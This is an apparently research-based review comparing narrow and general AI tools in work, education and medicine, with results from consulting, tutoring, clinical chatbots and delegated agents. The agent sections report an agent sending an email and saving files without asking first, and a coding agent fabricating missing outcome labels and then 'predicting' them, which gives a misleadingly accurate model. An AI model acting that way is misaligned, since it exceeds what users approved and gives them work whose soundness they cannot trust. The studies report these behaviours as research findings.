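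Participants drafted five ideas before developing one, and the experts graded these ideas as well. About half of the pairs without AI picked their own best idea, compared with 37% of the individuals and pairs who used it. Picking at random would succeed 20% of the time. The ideas were better with AI, which more than made up for the weaker choices. The researchers say the assistant may have praised whatever people suggested, or people may have understood ideas less well when they hadn't thought of them alone. They also note that participants may not have consulted the AI about the choice.

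### Proposals that cross professional lines

Without AI, R&D staff working alone tended to propose technical solutions, such as changing the product, and commercial staff tended to propose market-focused ones. With AI, both groups proposed a similar mix. The change was less clear among pairs. Without AI, their proposals leaned towards clustering at the technical and commercial ends, scoring 0.564 on a measure where an even spread scores 0.556. With AI, they scored 0.482, closer to a single cluster in the middle.

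The AI's breadth seems to have made up for missing expertise. A commercial manager can ask a general assistant about materials, and an engineer can ask it about shoppers, whereas a tool built for either department would probably serve only that department. But the two groups' proposals may also have been equally technical because GPT-4 wrote most of the text for both. Many participants kept more than 75% of the AI's sentences in their final proposals. The experts' scores didn't depend significantly on how technical a solution was, so more balanced proposals didn't earn higher grades.

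The researchers also compare people who regularly develop new products at work with people who seldom do. They report that AI let the less experienced group, working alone, match teams that included someone with more experience. However, their figures show that without AI, people working alone in the two groups produced work of almost equal quality, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations. AI raised quality by 0.32 standard deviations for the less experienced group and 0.43 for the more experienced group, so it didn't help the less experienced people more.

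The grades may also partly reflect length. Proposals by people working alone averaged 381 words without AI and nearly 900 with it. Among people without AI, longer proposals did not get better grades, which is some evidence against this explanation. But few of those proposals can have been as long as the typical one with AI, so it is weak evidence about how graders react to such a large difference. Better evidence is that AI also improved the five initial ideas.

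Procter & Gamble gave money to Harvard Business School during the project, and one of the researchers had been a paid consultant to the company. The researchers say they kept full intellectual independence.

### Work far from one's own field

R&D and commercial staff at Procter & Gamble work on the same products. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could take people further from their own field. The experiment took place in 2024 at IG, a British trading firm whose web analysts normally write the articles about investing on its website. The researchers asked 12 web analysts, 26 marketing specialists and 40 technology specialists, such as software developers and data scientists, to outline an article and then write it. Some had an AI tool that IG had built for its staff.

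*Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) gives the average grades out of 5. The marketing and technology specialists' grades are for work they did with AI.

| | Outline | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 4.05 | 3.42 |

When using AI, everyone produced outlines of similar quality, although the web analysts' outlines had been clearly better without AI. AI also brought the marketing specialists' articles up to the analysts' level, but the technology specialists' articles still scored about half a point lower.

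*Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) reports interviews in which some of the technology specialists explained how they had edited the AI's drafts. They treated the article as if it were technical documentation. They cut phrases that sounded like marketing, shortened the text so much that it was less likely to do well in search results, and removed the lines that invited readers to take action. One data scientist admitted to adding "random stuff" to make his article sound more like marketing. Marketing specialists knew what such an article was for, so they could tell which parts of a draft to keep.

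If the edits made the drafts worse, the technology specialists might have scored higher by changing nothing. This would fit the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with an AI that was better than they were tended to do worse than the AI alone. To check, the researchers would need grades for the AI's unedited drafts. If those drafts were good, a company should stop unqualified people from editing them, but if they were mediocre, it should give the editing to someone who can improve them.

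The study included only 12 web analysts, so their average grade is based on at most 12 articles. There could easily be a real difference between the analysts and the marketing specialists despite their similar grades. Time also matters, not just quality. Across all groups, participants took an average of 22 minutes to write the article with AI and 87 without it, and 23 minutes instead of 63 to write the outline. A company with too few web analysts might gladly accept a slightly worse article that takes a quarter of the time.

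The results from IG and Procter & Gamble are fairly easy to reconcile. Procter & Gamble's employees wrote proposals, which resemble IG's outlines more than its finished articles, and nobody had to turn a proposal into a working product. They also knew their own business well enough to judge suggestions from the other side of the business, as IG's marketing specialists did. Both studies suggest that a general assistant helps people work in fields close to their own, where they can still recognise a good answer. In more distant fields, its breadth lets them attempt the work, but they may not be able to tell which of its suggestions to keep.

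### Better text and worse images

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) examined two abilities of one system within the same job. In October 2024, 2,234 Americans recruited online had 40 minutes to make as many good advertisements as they could for a think tank's annual report. Each worked with another person or an AI agent and was not told which, but nearly 95% of those with the agent realised it was an AI. The agent, which ran on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, could chat, edit the text, choose photographs and create images with DALL-E 3, but only people could submit an advertisement.

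A separate group rated the advertisements on seven-point scales. Those made with the agent scored 0.32 points higher for text and 0.14 points lower for images. Raters were about equally likely to say they would click on either kind.

The image generator can't explain why people made worse images with the AI agent than with a human partner, since both kinds of team could use it. Ju and Aral think GPT-4o was poor at judging which pictures would appeal to people, while two people could discuss a picture until they both liked it. Nobody in the experiment worked alone, so the agent may still have helped people make better images than they would have made by themselves.

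Participants with the agent produced 50% more advertisements per person than those with a human partner, but the per-person figure divides a human team's output by two. This figure and the total of 11,024 advertisements imply that a team of two people made between seven and eight on average, and a person with the agent just under six. The agent therefore added less output than a second worker would have, though it was presumably much cheaper.

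Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times. Advertisements from the two kinds of team did equally well in clicks, cost per click and the time people spent reading the report. Advertisements with better text did get more clicks, and from this Ju and Aral estimate that the agent's better text raised the click rate by about 1%. Since only about 0.14% of views led to a click, that is one or two extra clicks for every 100,000 views. The strengths and weaknesses that raters noticed therefore made almost no difference in practice.

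People had some success finding out what the agent was good at. It wrote 58% of the text on average, compared with the 50% that a human partner writes by definition, and it wrote a larger share in the minutes after its partner praised its work. People who delegated more text produced better text but no better images. However, advertisements made with the agent were more alike, especially when it wrote more of the text.

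### Advice that someone has to carry out

In the consultants' product tasks, the assistant's text could serve as the finished product, but with business advice, someone has to choose among the suggestions and act on them. Dell'Acqua and colleagues contrast their results with a 2024 study by Otis and colleagues of small-scale entrepreneurs in Kenya who had access to generative AI. On average, the AI had no effect. Entrepreneurs who were already doing well benefited from its advice, while those doing badly tended to do worse when they followed it.

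An example with invented numbers shows how the same advice can have opposite effects. Suppose half of an assistant's suggestions would raise a shop's profits by 10% and the other half would lower them by 15%. An owner who picks a good suggestion 70% of the time gains

0.7 × 10% − 0.3 × 15% = 2.5%

on average. An owner who can't tell them apart picks a good one half the time and loses 2.5%. If there are equal numbers of both kinds of owner, the average effect is zero.

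This may help explain why studies disagree about who benefits from AI. The weaker consultants and the new customer-support workers could use much of what the AI wrote unchanged, so they could benefit without being good judges of it. IG's technology specialists and the struggling entrepreneurs had to make more decisions of their own. But other differences between the studies could matter just as much. A Kenyan shopkeeper may lack the money to follow good advice, and a language model probably has less information about small businesses in Kenya than about American consumer goods.

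### Assigned tasks

In the studies of consultants, Procter & Gamble, IG and advertising, the researchers chose the tasks. In the terms of Vafa and colleagues, the experiments measured performance on a fixed set of tasks, not on the tasks people would have chosen to give the assistant. If the consultants had chosen for themselves, some might never have given GPT-4 the brand case, and others might have given it something even less suitable.

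The consultants were also under some pressure to use the assistant, and almost 98% of those who had it used it at least once. Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that people who take up AI voluntarily are more often male and more confident with technology, so the benefits in an ordinary office may be less evenly spread.

A broad assistant may also change which tasks people attempt. IG's software developers wrote articles about investing because the researchers asked them to, and without AI few would have volunteered. But Rand quotes Iavor Bojinov, one of the researchers: "AI makes you feel like you can do anything." If people with a general assistant take on more work outside their own field, they will more often be in the same position as these developers. Experiments with assigned tasks can measure how well people do such work, but not how often they would choose to do it.

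### Stronger models and the same boundary

All of these results come from models that are now two or three years old. (The model used at IG is unclear, since neither Candelon and Bojinov nor Rand names it.) Dell'Acqua and colleagues write that any task may move inside the boundary when a new model comes out, and Candelon and Bojinov expect the same of the limit they found at IG. The Procter & Gamble experiment included a small test of this, because participants in the July workshop had GPT-4o. Their results were similar to those from the earlier workshops, but GPT-4o was close in ability to the model used there, so the comparison provides little evidence about today's models.

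The brand case is probably the result most at risk from better models. It depended on GPT-4 missing a few details in some interview notes, and a current model may well find them. The simple model of the consultants' accuracy shows what would follow. If the AI is right with probability p, and a fraction f of people adopt its answer, accuracy becomes

84.5% + f × (p − 84.5%).

AI then helps whenever p is above 84.5%, and the people who rely on it most gain most. If p were 95% and people relied on the AI as much as they seem to have in 2023, the group with GPT-4 alone would reach about 86% and the group that also had training about 88%. The trained group, which had the worst results in 2023, would then have the best, even though nobody had become better at recognising a wrong answer.

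The technology specialists' problem may last longer. A better model would write better drafts, but someone who doesn't know what an article is for can still spoil a good draft. The specialists would do better only if they left the draft alone, or if the assistant explained why the parts they wanted to cut were there.

Repeating the brand case with a current model would show whether that particular weakness has gone. Even if it has, the boundary may remain. The researchers chose the case by looking for something GPT-4 couldn't do, and a similar search today might find another task the current model can't do. They would need to draw tasks at random from consultants' real work to find out how much of it the AI still can't do.

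## Narrow and general tools compared on the same work

A narrow tool helped Swedish radiologists find more cancers, while a general assistant led some consultants to recommend the wrong brand. We can't judge from these results whether narrow tools are better, because the work, the workers and the AI all differed. A fair comparison would use the same task, the same kind of people and, ideally, a single model with only its scope varied.

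If the narrow tool did better, we would still want to know why. It might be more accurate, have more predictable limits, fit better into the way people already work, or prevent uses that harm them. The reason matters to anyone choosing a tool, because a better general model could match the narrow tool's accuracy within months but wouldn't prevent those harmful uses.

### An open chat and a restricted tutor

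An experiment in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023 comes close to a fair comparison. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 students over four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam without notes or AI. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

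Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others also had "GPT Base" or "GPT Tutor", two chat windows that looked the same and were much like ChatGPT. Both ran on GPT-4 and differed only in their hidden instructions. GPT Base's instructions were to tutor the student and follow their requests carefully. GPT Tutor's were to ask what the student had tried, give hints but never the full solution, and discuss only the problem. GPT Tutor's instructions also included the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

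| Average score | Books and notes | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice problems | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| Exam without AI | 32% | 27% | 32% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. But in the exam, students who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI (margin of error about 3% to 30% lower). Students who had used GPT Tutor did about as well as those without AI, so its restrictions seem to have prevented the harm without improving learning.

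The students misjudged these effects. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought it had improved their exam results. A school that chose between the two tools by asking students how much they had learned could easily miss that those with GPT Base had learned less.

### Correct answers and withheld answers

GPT Tutor had two advantages over GPT Base. It had the right answers, and it didn't simply give them to the user. Having the right answers mattered because GPT-4 often got these problems wrong. When the researchers asked GPT Base "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time.

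We can partly separate the two advantages because Bastani and colleagues estimated how each tool's effect varied with GPT Base's error rate on a problem. The table compares each tool's average effect with its predicted effect on a problem that GPT Base always gets right. Effects are in percentage points relative to students without AI.

| | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Practice, on average | +13.7 | +36.1 |
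| Practice, if GPT Base makes no errors | +36.2 | +33.7 |
| Exam, on average | −5.4 | −0.4 |
| Exam, if GPT Base makes no errors | −3.5 | +2.9 |

During practice, GPT Tutor's lead disappears when GPT Base makes no errors, so the correct solutions seem to explain nearly all of it. On the exam, the gap between the tools is just as large when GPT Base makes no errors. Neither exam figure in the last row is statistically significant on its own, so this is only tentative evidence that withholding answers protected students' learning.

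The students' messages are consistent with this. At some point, most students with GPT Base just copied in the question or asked for the answer. Students with GPT Tutor sent more messages, and over the four sessions they learned to ask for help or try their own answers. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used GPT Base as a "crutch".

A current model would probably solve nearly all of these problems. If the estimates still held, an open chat would now match the tutor during practice but would still leave students less prepared for the exam. An experiment could test this by adding two more groups, one whose chatbot had the solutions and gave them out freely, and one whose chatbot had no solutions and gave only hints.

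### Practice scores and exam scores

Compared with no AI, GPT Base is better for getting practice problems done but worse for learning maths. The choice is easy for a school, since its aim is for students to learn. Many jobs are harder to classify because people have AI for only some of their work.

Suppose someone goes on to do similar problems, with AI for a share s of them. If the effects in the experiment persisted, using GPT Base would pay off on average when

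13.7s > 5.4(1 − s), that is, when s > 0.28.

If an open chat made no errors, s would only have to be above about 0.09. By this measure, most office workers could ignore the loss of skill.

However, the calculation leaves out the skill people need to check the AI's answers, and the possibility that the few occasions when they have to work without it may be the most serious ones. Bastani and colleagues give the example of aviation, where the US regulator advised pilots to use the autopilot less so that they would keep the skills to fly safely when it fails.

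### When open assistants help people learn

Open assistants can improve learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without an ordinary AI assistant. Immediately afterwards, all the students took a test without AI. Those who had used the assistant did better, and part of their gain remained a week later. The gain lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them.

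The students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and looking things up, which may explain why they learned more. The Turkish students worked on problems that each had a single right answer, so copying it left them little else to do. An assistant that can do many things gives people more good and bad ways to use it, and the task affects which they choose.

Restricted tutors can also do well compared with human tutors. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in British schools, a tutoring model called LearnLM helped students correct their maths mistakes as well as human tutors did. The researchers measured immediate results and say that measuring lasting ones would require a longer study.

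Some products combine narrow and general tools. In *Generative AI alone may not be enough*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2025) gave students a narrow tool that reviewed their mathematical proofs and a general maths chatbot. The combination improved students' homework, and those who used the proof reviewer more had higher exam scores. But these students may simply have worked harder, so this isn't strong evidence that the proof reviewer helped more than the chatbot.

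A restricted tutor can prevent harmful uses only if students can't also use an unrestricted chatbot. In the Turkish experiment, staff watched the classroom to make sure nobody opened another website. At home, a student whose tutor refuses to give the answer can ask ChatGPT.

Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, found signs that this happens on a large scale. They work for McGraw Hill, which publishes the maths program ALEKS, and analysed ten years of the program's data. They compared word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, with problems that students solve on an interactive graph. ALEKS had not become any broader, but ChatGPT's release gave its students access to a general assistant. In the eleven quarters after the release, time spent on the word problems fell by 27% for college students, 31% for high-school students and 9% for middle-school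 students, and did not detectably change for ten-year-olds.

There is good evidence that restrictions can prevent a harmful use while people are working with the restricted tool. An employer who wants trainees to learn by doing would also have to control their access to other tools or persuade them not to use those tools in the same harmful way.

### Models trained for medicine

The most direct comparisons of accuracy come from medicine, where companies sell specialised products for questions that general assistants also answer. But a model with extra medical training can still be general in scope, because a developer can add that training without removing the model's other abilities.

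Google's MedGemma builds on the general model Gemma 3, so comparing the two is close to comparing the same model with and without specialised training. According to *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, MedGemma did only slightly worse than general models of the same size on non-medical tests. On tasks with medical images, it beat much larger general models. Its smallest version needed about 500 times less computation than the most compute-intensive model in the comparison, which matters to a hospital that wants to run a model on its own machines.

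Most other specialised models have done less well against the leading general ones. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, the larger MedGemma often came second, but the other medical models did no better than several general ones. The researchers warn that this doesn't prove medical training is useless, because the models also differed in age, size and overall ability. On the clinical cases in *LiveClin* (2026), OpenAI's general models o3 and GPT-5 scored highest, and the medical model Lingshu-32B scored clearly below senior doctors.

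Older results were often more favourable to specialised models. *GastroGPT* describes a model for gastroenterology that scored 8.1 out of 10 on ten simulated cases, compared with 7.0 for Claude, 5.7 for Google's Bard and 5.2 for GPT-4. The specialised model's developers ran the comparison, but the experts who graded the answers didn't know which model each answer came from. All three general models are now several generations old.

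General models have become more accurate than many models whose main advantage was medical training. Specialised products are harder to assess because they may combine a strong model with a selected library of sources and an interface for doctors.

### Opposite verdicts on OpenEvidence

The best-studied of these products is OpenEvidence, a chatbot that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature. Its maker estimates that 40% of American physicians use it. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, another assistant for clinicians, with three general models. The comparison used 500 questions from MedQA, which resembles the American medical licensing exam, and 500 prompts from HealthBench, which scores answers against criteria written by doctors.

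| | MedQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.4% | 87.7% |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 75.2% |

The gaps on MedQA were fairly small, and OpenEvidence did not do significantly worse than Claude. The larger gaps on HealthBench came mainly from completeness, communication and attention to context. Some of the prompts test skills that a reference tool for doctors may not need, such as explaining things to people with different levels of expertise. GPT-4.1, another general model, graded the answers. The general models may also have seen some of the questions in training.

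The researchers, most of them at the hospital group NYU Langone, published a later version in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. In *Generalist Versus Specialist*, Spichak (2026) reports that they added 100 questions based on real queries from doctors and had 12 doctors grade the answers without knowing their source. Newer general models again did best.

Two weeks later, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion. In this study, 149 doctors compared pairs of answers to 620 real questions, again without knowing which system had written them. They preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on accuracy, usefulness, sources, completeness and ease of checking. On accuracy, they chose OpenEvidence over GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons, chose GPT-5.5 in 15%, and rated the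 two about equal in the rest.

| | NYU Langone, 2026 | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the real questions | doctors using ChatGPT | doctors using OpenEvidence |
| Judges | 12 doctors at one institution | 149 doctors in 36 states |
| Method | scored each answer on its own | chose between two answers |
| Better system | general models | OpenEvidence |

Both studies have possible conflicts of interest. OpenEvidence supplied the questions for the study it won, ran the survey and paid the doctors. None of the authors works for the company, and an independent statistician analysed the results. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 doctors OpenEvidence emailed completed the survey. In the other study, the senior author, Eric Oermann, had disclosed consulting work for Google, which makes Gemini. OpenEvidence also says the NYU researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product,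 and that it refused. Oermann told Spichak that he and his colleagues stand by the study and disclosed their relevant interests.

### How both results could be right

Doctors may send different questions to different tools. Adam Rodman, a doctor Spichak interviewed, uses OpenEvidence to look up something simple, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. If many doctors do this, each tool will receive the questions it handles best.

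| | Specialised tool | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Look-ups | 90% | 80% |
| Difficult cases | 70% | 80% |
| Test with 80% look-ups | 86% | 80% |
| Test with 20% look-ups | 74% | 80% |

The specialised tool scores higher than the general one on the first test and lower on the second, although neither system has changed. Doctors with equal numbers of both kinds of question would get 80% right with either system alone, and 85% by using the better one for each kind.

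The source of the questions can't fully explain why the two tests gave different results, because the doctors in Feng's study also preferred OpenEvidence on HealthBench, where GPT-4.1, as grader, had ranked it last. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's wins exceeded its losses by 14 percentage points on HealthBench, compared with 25 on the questions from its own users. The use of an AI grader probably doesn't explain the difference either, since the models that Feng and colleagues tried as judges mostly agreed with the doctors about which system was best. The difference may have arisen because OpenEvidence improved in the nine months between the tests, or because choosing between two answers is different from scoring one against a list of criteria.

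It is also unclear how well the doctors could judge accuracy. They typically took about two minutes to read two answers and give five ratings. Every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one, and participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues likewise trusted longer explanations more. When Feng and colleagues counted only answers that doctors rated "much better", OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy fell from 25 points to 10.

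The evidence doesn't show that either kind of product is more accurate in general. Feng and colleagues think their result suggests that customising an AI for a group of users can improve the answers they get, and note that they gave the general models little medical prompting. A company could probably close some of the gap by customising a general model. Neither study shows which product leads to better care, as Spichak's experts also stress.

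### The public and a medical chatbot

A more accurate model may not help much if people can't use it well. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults written descriptions of medical problems. Participants had to name possible causes and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

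The models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when the researchers gave them the full descriptions, but people using the same models named one less than 35% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models. The models alone chose the right next step 56% of the time, while people chose it about 43% of the time whether or not they used the models.

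The conversations show where the correct answers were lost.

| | A relevant condition appears |
|---|---|
| Model's answer when given the full description | 95% |
| Conversation between model and user | about 69% |
| User's final answer | under 35% |

About 26 percentage points were lost before the model had mentioned a relevant condition, and at least another 34 afterwards. The first loss came partly from users leaving out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message was incomplete, and the user added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. The second loss came from how users chose among the model's suggestions. Models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.3, of which 39% were relevant, so they did little better than if they had picked suggestions at random.

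People with more medical knowledge may avoid much of this loss. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed written cases with or without an LLM. Those with one put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. The cases and the task were different, but medical students probably know which symptoms to mention and can recognise a good suggestion. This fits the results from the trading firm IG, where marketing specialists made better use of an AI's draft than software developers did.

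Bean and colleagues did not test a narrow tool, so their study can't show that one would have done better. But a tool built for this one job could ask every user about the important symptoms and then make a single clear recommendation. Newer general models may also ask better questions. The researchers found that neither exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how well real people would do, so comparing the two kinds of tool would require testing both with real people.

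### A general model in a narrow job

A narrow product can avoid some of these problems by getting its information directly. For example, nobody had to describe the case to MASAI's screening tool or to the customer-support assistant.

Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, tried to achieve the same with a language model that checks clinicians' notes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes the company's first system, which used decision trees (fixed sequences of questions and rules) to remind clinicians how to treat some common conditions. It was narrow in both its job and its knowledge, and it couldn't handle the variety of patients at the clinics.

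Penda then tried an early assistant based on a language model. It saw some improvements in care after clinicians received the AI's feedback, but it needed to persuade more of them to use the assistant. It also wanted the assistant to step in at important decisions without causing alert fatigue, in which people see so many warnings that they start to ignore them. The later version, AI Consult, was meant to solve these problems.

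A more selective assistant can be more useful even if it catches fewer mistakes. To use invented numbers, suppose clinicians make a mistake in 10 of every 100 visits.

| | Warns about most things | Warns only when fairly sure |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes it catches | 8 | 6 |
| False alarms | 18 | 4.5 |
| Share of warnings that are useful | 31% | 57% |

If clinicians act on every useful warning, the first version prevents more mistakes. But if false alarms lead them to ignore half its warnings, it prevents only four, while the second version still prevents six as long as they act on its warnings.

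Penda's experience suggests that a tool with a narrow job can still benefit from broad knowledge. A clinic treats all sorts of illnesses, so a system that checks its notes needs some knowledge of all of them. The clinician only needs to know when a warning will appear and what it means, not everything the model can do.

This is reasonable evidence that fit with the workflow matters, but it doesn't show how much, because the two assistants and the decision trees differed in too many ways. A better test would give some clinicians a model as an open chat and others the same model as an automatic checker of their notes, then compare mistakes, time spent and patients' health.

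### How predictable are a narrow tool's limits?

Predictable limits are perhaps the most intuitive reason to prefer a narrow tool, but also the reason with the least direct evidence. The experiments with radiologists showed that people can know exactly what a tool is for and still not know which of its answers are wrong.

GastroGPT's developers reported that its scores varied less than those of the general models, with a variance of 35 compared with 97 to 260, so a doctor would have had a better idea of what to expect from it. But GastroGPT also had the highest average, and a system that often scores near the top of a ten-point scale has less room to vary. Consistent scores also don't show whether doctors could tell which answers were bad.

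General assistants can be unpredictable. In Bean's study, two people described the symptoms of a dangerous bleed around the brain in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A tool with fixed questions and rules would give both people the same advice if they gave the same answers, but a narrow product built on a language model might not.

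Some specialised products instead make their answers easier to check. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician Spichak interviewed, prefers OpenEvidence partly because it gives references and lays out its answers for clinicians. The doctors in Feng's study also found its answers easier to verify, especially when they could see the citations. However, the doctors agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance about which of two answers was easier to verify, and none had to find an actual mistake. References are also little help to people who take them as proof without reading them, as many of the Copilot users in the London interviews did.

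In a fairly simple direct test, doctors could use each product for a month and then predict which of fifty new questions it would get wrong, without first seeing its answers. If they predicted the specialised product's errors more accurately, and used it better as a result, that would be good evidence that narrow tools have more predictable limits.

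## Delegating to agents that act across many tasks

A doctor who gets a bad answer from a medical chatbot can ignore it, but an agent may act on a bad answer before anyone reads it. People who delegate to an agent therefore have to judge whether it should take an action, as well as whether its information is correct. For example, a student's agent could write an accurate, polite email to a professor but send it a day before the student wanted to.

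Breadth makes this harder, because the same agent may search files, book flights and send messages. Some of these actions are easy to undo and others aren't. As a rough rule, it is worth having the agent ask for approval when

p × d × c > k.

Here p is the chance that the action is unwanted, d is the chance that the user notices this when asked, c is the harm the action would do, and k is the burden of asking. Suppose 2% of an agent's emails are unwanted, each of these does as much harm as losing an hour's work, and reading a preview takes half a minute. If the user would notice every bad email, previews save an average of 1.2 minutes per email, which is more than the time spent reading them. If 2% of new files are unwanted and each takes a minute to delete, previewing every file saves only about a second per file. And if the user would notice only one bad email in five, email previews save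 about 14 seconds each, which is less than the time spent reading them.

### Plans that looked right

The plan-then-execute experiment by He and colleagues gives some idea of how often people notice such problems. The agent ran on GPT-3.5 and acted in a simulation, so no real money moved. For each task, it wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into one action, such as a payment.

One group of participants let the agent plan and act alone. A second group approved or changed each action, a third edited only the plan, and a fourth did both. The researchers chose three tasks for which the agent's plan was flawed and three for which it was correct. For each task, the table shows how many people in the first group trusted the plan and how often the task succeeded in three of the groups. The trust figures are calculated from the paper's calibration scores.

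| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Success: agent alone | Success: person approves actions | Success: person edits plan and approves actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | flawed | 89% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | flawed | 79% | 78% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | flawed | 90% | 44% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | correct | 94% | 95% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | correct | 87% | 98% | 91% | 90% |
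| Plan a trip to Japan | correct | 81% | 6% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 87% | 54% | 53% | 56% |

In the two groups that could not edit the plans, people trusted the flawed plans exactly as often as the correct ones, about 87% of the time. The currency task shows why the flaws were hard to see. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The plan listed both transactions in detail, but under a single main step. Because the agent took only one action per main step, it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. The plan included everything in the request, so people could spot the flaw only if they remembered this rule from the tutorial. Approving the actions didn't help, because people could change an action but not add a missing one.

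For the trip to Japan, the plan was fine, but the agent usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who approved each action could correct this, and their success rate rose from 6% to 23%, though most of them still let the wrong itinerary through.

He and his co-authors count trust in any flawed plan as misplaced, which seems too strict. The credit card plan left out a step, but the agent still completed the task 78% of the time when working alone, so most people who trusted it got what they wanted. Judging by results, people trusted the agent too much with the trip, the currency exchange and the TV repair.

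People also made good plans worse. Those who edited the plan and left the actions to the agent succeeded at the alarm task 75% of the time, compared with 95% for the agent alone. Average success ranged from 47% to 56% across the four groups, with no significant differences. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes, so people would have less to correct but as many chances to make a good plan worse. Nobody did the tasks without the agent, so the experiment doesn't show whether delegating helped.

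### One agent and five kinds of task

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) examined whether people trust an agent equally with everything it can do. They had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. Each student did five tasks that differed in privacy, stakes and whether the action could be undone, and rated the agent from 1 to 5 after each one.

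| Task | Privacy risk | Stakes | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | low | low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | moderate | moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | low | moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | low | low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | moderate | high | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

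Trust varied by task, almost entirely because of the email. Trust differed by only 0.15 points across the other four tasks. The students' wish for the agent to ask first varied much more and was significantly stronger for the email than for any other task.

All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them, although the task was to draft and send one. One said, "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context." Pochampally and her co-authors use the term "delegation regret" for the feeling that an agent did something competently but should have asked first. It also came up in the scheduling task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved the schedule as a file.

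The researchers suggest that people worry less about high stakes than about actions that they can't undo and that other people will see. They cite the assignment check, which had the highest stakes, but few students wanted the agent to ask first. However, the agent only checked the assignment and the student would have submitted it, so there was nothing irreversible to approve. The email also had the lowest rating for success, which may explain part of the drop in trust. It is less likely to explain why students wanted to approve the email, because the schedule had the next lowest rating and few students wanted the agent to ask first about that.

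These students all attended one American university and did the tasks in the same order, with made-up documents and a test email account. They were also reacting to a version of OpenClaw that sent emails without a preview, which other agents may not do. Still, the results suggest that people can carry over an opinion of an agent's ability from one task to another, as Biswas and colleagues found with an assistant, but want the agent to have different permissions for each task.

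### Finished work that people cannot explain

Agents can also produce work that their users cannot check. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 professionals at a large technology company 30 minutes to build a model to predict which employees would leave their jobs. Five were data scientists, and the rest were designers, product managers and software engineers. They used GitHub Copilot, a programming tool, as an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The task came from a real hiring test, for which applicants had several days and no AI.

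According to the instructions, the data did not record who had left. When the researchers simply gave the agent these instructions, it made up the missing information from other columns and then "predicted" it from the same columns. For instance, an agent might label everyone who works long hours as a leaver and then find that long hours predict leaving. Such a model can be over 90% accurate on the made-up labels without giving any information about who will really leave. Fifteen participants produced a working model. Eleven of the models had this flaw, and none of the 11 people noticed it. The researchers had classed four of the 11 as experts, based on their self-rated data-science experience.

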